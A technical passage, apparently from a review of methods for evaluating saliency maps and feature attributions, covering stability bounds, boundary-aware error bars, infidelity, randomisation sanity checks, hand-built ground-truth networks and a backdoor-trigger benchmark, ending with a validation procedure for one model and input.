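A different method leads in each column. αβ-LRP was the most stable, but its maps also depended least on what the model had learned. After the researchers replaced all the trained weights with random ones, its maps still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. Some of its stability may therefore come from this weak dependence.

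### Stability for most pairs of inputs

The worst case may be so rare that users never encounter it. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use a condition that allows exceptions. A score is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $M$ if, for two inputs drawn from the data that lie within $r$ of each other,

$$P\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le M\,\|x - x'\|\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

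They define the same property for attributions and prove that if the score has it, so do the attributions from SHAP and some other methods that mask features. The constant for the attributions grows with $M$ and the number of features.

Suppose the score never changes by more than $M$ per unit of distance. A SHAP value averages differences between the scores of two masked inputs, so it changes by at most $2M$ per unit of distance, and a map of $d$ such values changes by at most $2M\sqrt d$. For a photograph with 150,000 colour values, that is about $775M$, a very loose limit.

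The argument doesn't carry over to saliency maps, because a limit on the score's slope doesn't limit how fast that slope changes, as the rippled line shows.

Sampling works better for this property than for the worst case. If 300 independently drawn pairs contain no exception, $\alpha$ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. However, few photographs in a dataset are close neighbours, so a tester has to create neighbours by adding noise, and the result applies only to those noisy copies. An attacker can also deliberately pick one of the rare exceptions.

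### Error bars that depend on the boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) gives each attribution an error bar that widens where the decision boundary is complicated. The method starts with attributions for known inputs and estimates how much they reveal about the attribution of a new input.

One method compares inputs by sampling points on the decision boundary and estimating the length $d(m, m')$ of the shortest path along the boundary between each pair. The similarity of two boundary points is $e^{-\lambda d(m, m')}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The similarity $k$ of two inputs away from the boundary is an average over pairs of boundary points, with more weight on points near the two inputs. Folds in the boundary lengthen the paths and so tend to lower the similarity.

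A Gaussian process, a regression method that attaches a variance to each estimate, turns these similarities into error bars. The simplest case has one known input, no noise, and similarities scaled so that each input's similarity to itself is 1. If the new input has similarity $k$ to the known one, the variance of its estimate is $1 - k^2$, which is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5.

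Bending a flat piece of the boundary can raise the similarity of two inputs, although Hill and colleagues state a theorem that it lowers the similarity of every pair. This can happen when a bump bulges toward two neighbouring inputs, because the weight concentrates around its tip, which can shorten the average path.

The main experiment tested whether the error bars shrank as models were regularised more strongly. The average variance fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on German Credit, a table of loan applicants, and from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST, but barely changed on CIFAR-10 (0.029 to 0.028). On MNIST, the variance from an ordinary Gaussian process, which does not take the decision boundary into account, stayed almost the same (4.00 to 3.99). But the error bars of BayesSHAP, which reflect sampling noise in the attribution, also shrank on MNIST, from 0.025 to 0.008.

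The boundary-aware error bars usually change with regularisation, but Hill and colleagues did not test whether attributions with wide error bars are wrong more often. They also used KernelSHAP instead of gradients to explain the models in most of their experiments.

The method has two further limits for saliency maps. Its variance formula doesn't use the attribution values, so a saliency map and a constant map get the same error bars. The formula also depends only on the decision boundary, so the error bars would stay the same even if multiplying the score by a positive, oscillating function changed the gradient's direction.

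### Does the attribution predict changes in the score?

Infidelity, another measure from Yeh and colleagues, is the average squared gap between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the actual change:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random perturbation. For a saliency map, this is just the average squared linearity error for the step $e = -I$. Infidelity is more useful for comparing several attributions of the same input.

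The comparison depends on the perturbation. For the kinked classifier at $(0, 0.9)$, if the perturbation raises or lowers feature 2 by 0.05 with equal probability, the saliency map $(1, 0)$ has an infidelity of zero. If the change is 0.6 instead, the map's infidelity is 2, because raising feature 2 lowers the score by 2 while the map predicts no change.

The boundary normal $(1, -4)$ does worse on the same test, with an infidelity of 2.96, because it predicts a large effect from lowering feature 2 when there is none. The lowest possible infidelity is 1, reached when the attribution for feature 2 is −1.67. This fits a general result of Yeh and colleagues, described by Sarpong and Commey, that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a smoothed gradient. A user who wants to know what would flip the class should therefore choose perturbations that move toward the boundary.

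Infidelity also treats attributions as rates of change. For the linear classifier with gradient $(3, 1)$, the saliency map has zero infidelity, but gradient times input, which is $(6, 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, does not. The second map's infidelity is nonzero because the map already contains the feature values, not because it is wrong. A tester has to divide by those values before applying the formula.

### Does the attribution depend on what the model learned?

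Adebayo and colleagues introduced two randomisation tests in 2018. One replaces the model's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and checks whether the attribution changes. The other trains a new model on shuffled labels and checks whether its attributions differ from the original model's. If an attribution looks much the same after either change, it can't explain what the model learned.

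Sarpong and Commey list saliency maps, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as passing both tests. Guided backpropagation failed both, although its maps often show clear outlines of the object.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can make the randomisation test hard to interpret. If an image has a black background stored as 0, gradient times input is zero across the background for both trained and random models. The outline of the object therefore remains visible after randomisation, even if the gradient changes completely. Comparing the gradients before the multiplication avoids this problem.

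A map can also pass the randomisation test without containing any information. Fresh random noise passes, for example, because it changes completely each time it is recomputed. Binder, Weber and colleagues made this criticism in 2023 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They also showed that strongly active channels in the lower layers are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output after the upper layers are randomised. Even a faithful map may therefore keep some of its structure, so the test is a poor way to rank methods.

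*Playing the Network Backward* treats a backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures how far randomisation moves that distribution. The paths moved from the first randomised layer onward, even for methods whose attribution maps kept part of their pattern. Those maps still failed the randomisation test, because users see the map and not the paths, but the failure came from projecting the paths onto pixels.

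### Models in which the right answer is known

Because a trained network may ignore features planted in its data, Zhang and colleagues set the network weights by hand in AttributionLab. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and predicts the most common colour. The correct attribution is positive for pixels of the predicted colour, negative for pixels of the other counted colours, and zero for the background.

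Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, $(0, 0, 0)$, and passed with the true background colour, $(20, 20, 20)$, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues had built the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. As a result, Integrated Gradients gave background pixels random positive and negative attributions when the baseline was black.

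They used the same network to check removal tests, which replace pixels and measure how the output changes. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer and by their scores on three removal tests, then computed the rank correlation between the known-answer ranking and each test's ranking. Sensitivity-N replaces random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attributions.

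| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Removal tests agreed less with the truth when the replaced pixels were unfamiliar to the network, and insertion tests did no better than chance. The exact values are doubtful, because the appendix's rankings of eight methods for the unpredictable network give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, all lower than the reported ones. Retraining on the altered images, as DiffROAR does, makes them familiar but tests a new model instead of the original.

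AttributionLab's results tables don't include the plain gradient, and this network would be an odd place to test it. Each colour detector's response peaks at its target value and falls to zero one unit to either side. Every relevant pixel therefore sits on a kink, where the derivative depends on a software convention. The usual convention sets a ReLU's slope at zero to zero, which makes the derivative 1 and wrongly suggests that a higher value would strengthen the response.

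Zhang and colleagues state that a method that fails the test on one network can't be reliable for all networks, but that passing on one network doesn't show it is reliable for any other. They did not test transformers.

### A planted trigger in a trained network

Planting a backdoor in a network makes the explanation for some of its predictions partly known. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a trigger pattern to some training images and gave those images a chosen false label. The trained network then predicts that label whenever the trigger is present.

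BackX tests whether an attribution method can find the trigger that makes a network mislabel an image. The benchmark replaces the pixels the method ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean version of the image. If the method found the trigger, the false label disappears. Because the replacements are real image content, the altered images are less unfamiliar to the network than images with grey or black patches, although a partly removed trigger may still be new to it.

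Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Pixel-level methods generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. Plain-gradient methods and their variants did best on CIFAR-10, while path-integration methods did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger.

Saliency maps did better on all three datasets when the researchers ranked pixels by absolute value. The sign of a derivative only shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. If a trigger has white and black pixels, the derivatives may be positive on the white ones and negative on the black ones, in which case a signed ranking would put the black ones at the bottom.

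More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network needs little fine-tuning of its weights to learn an obvious trigger.

The known answer is also less complete than in AttributionLab, because the network may use only one corner of the trigger if that is enough to change the prediction. A faithful map would then score poorly for leaving out the rest. A backdoor is also an unusually strong shortcut, so a method that finds one may still do badly on an ordinary photograph, where the evidence is spread over many features.

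Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text by Bastings and colleagues, who planted words that give away the label, verified that the trained model relied on them, and checked whether attributions ranked those words near the top. A developer can run this test on a copy of the model, but the copy will differ from the original because it has learned to use the planted words.

### A procedure for one model and one input

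The steps below apply to a saliency map that is meant to explain why the model chose one class over another.

1. Choose the rival class and use the logit difference $f$. If the map comes from a smoothed score, check that this score gives the same class, and discard the map if it doesn't.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones and recompute the map. If most of the pattern survives, discard the method for this model.
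3. Run several attacks toward the rival class and keep the nearest point where the class changes. Bisect the line back to the input to place the point on the boundary. If no attack succeeds, use the map only for claims about small changes.
4. Measure the linearity error along the line to that point, and search for larger errors at the same distance. An error close to $|f(x)|$ means that the size of the gradient says little about how far away the boundary is.
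5. Compute the cosine between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the boundary point. If it is low, discard the saliency map as an explanation of the decision. The gradient at the boundary point is the better guide to what would flip the class.
6. Search for an image that looks the same and has the same class but a different map. If bright pixels move within an object, discard claims about individual pixels. If they move to another object, discard the map.
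7. Replace the highlighted region with plausible content, such as the same region of a similar photograph, and do the same for regions of equal size that the map ranks low. If the highlighted region matters no more than the others, discard the map as a guide to important regions.

Integrated Gradients explains the change in a model's output from a baseline to the input, which steps 4 and 5 don't test. Repeating the attribution with a second reasonable baseline is more informative. If the important regions change, the explanation holds only for the baseline that produced it.

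None of the thresholds is settled. In the kinked classifier at $(0, 0.9)$, the cosine in step 5 is 0.24, which is clearly low. A cosine of 0.8 might be high enough for a user who only wants to find the most important region, but it is too low for someone who plans to change particular features.

Steps 5 and 7 can also give opposite answers. A standard image network often has a decision boundary so close to the input that an invisible change is enough to reach it. An attribution map can match the normal to the boundary there and still fail when a whole region of the image changes. Such a map correctly describes the network's weakness to tiny perturbations, but a user who asked which object the network recognised should discard it.
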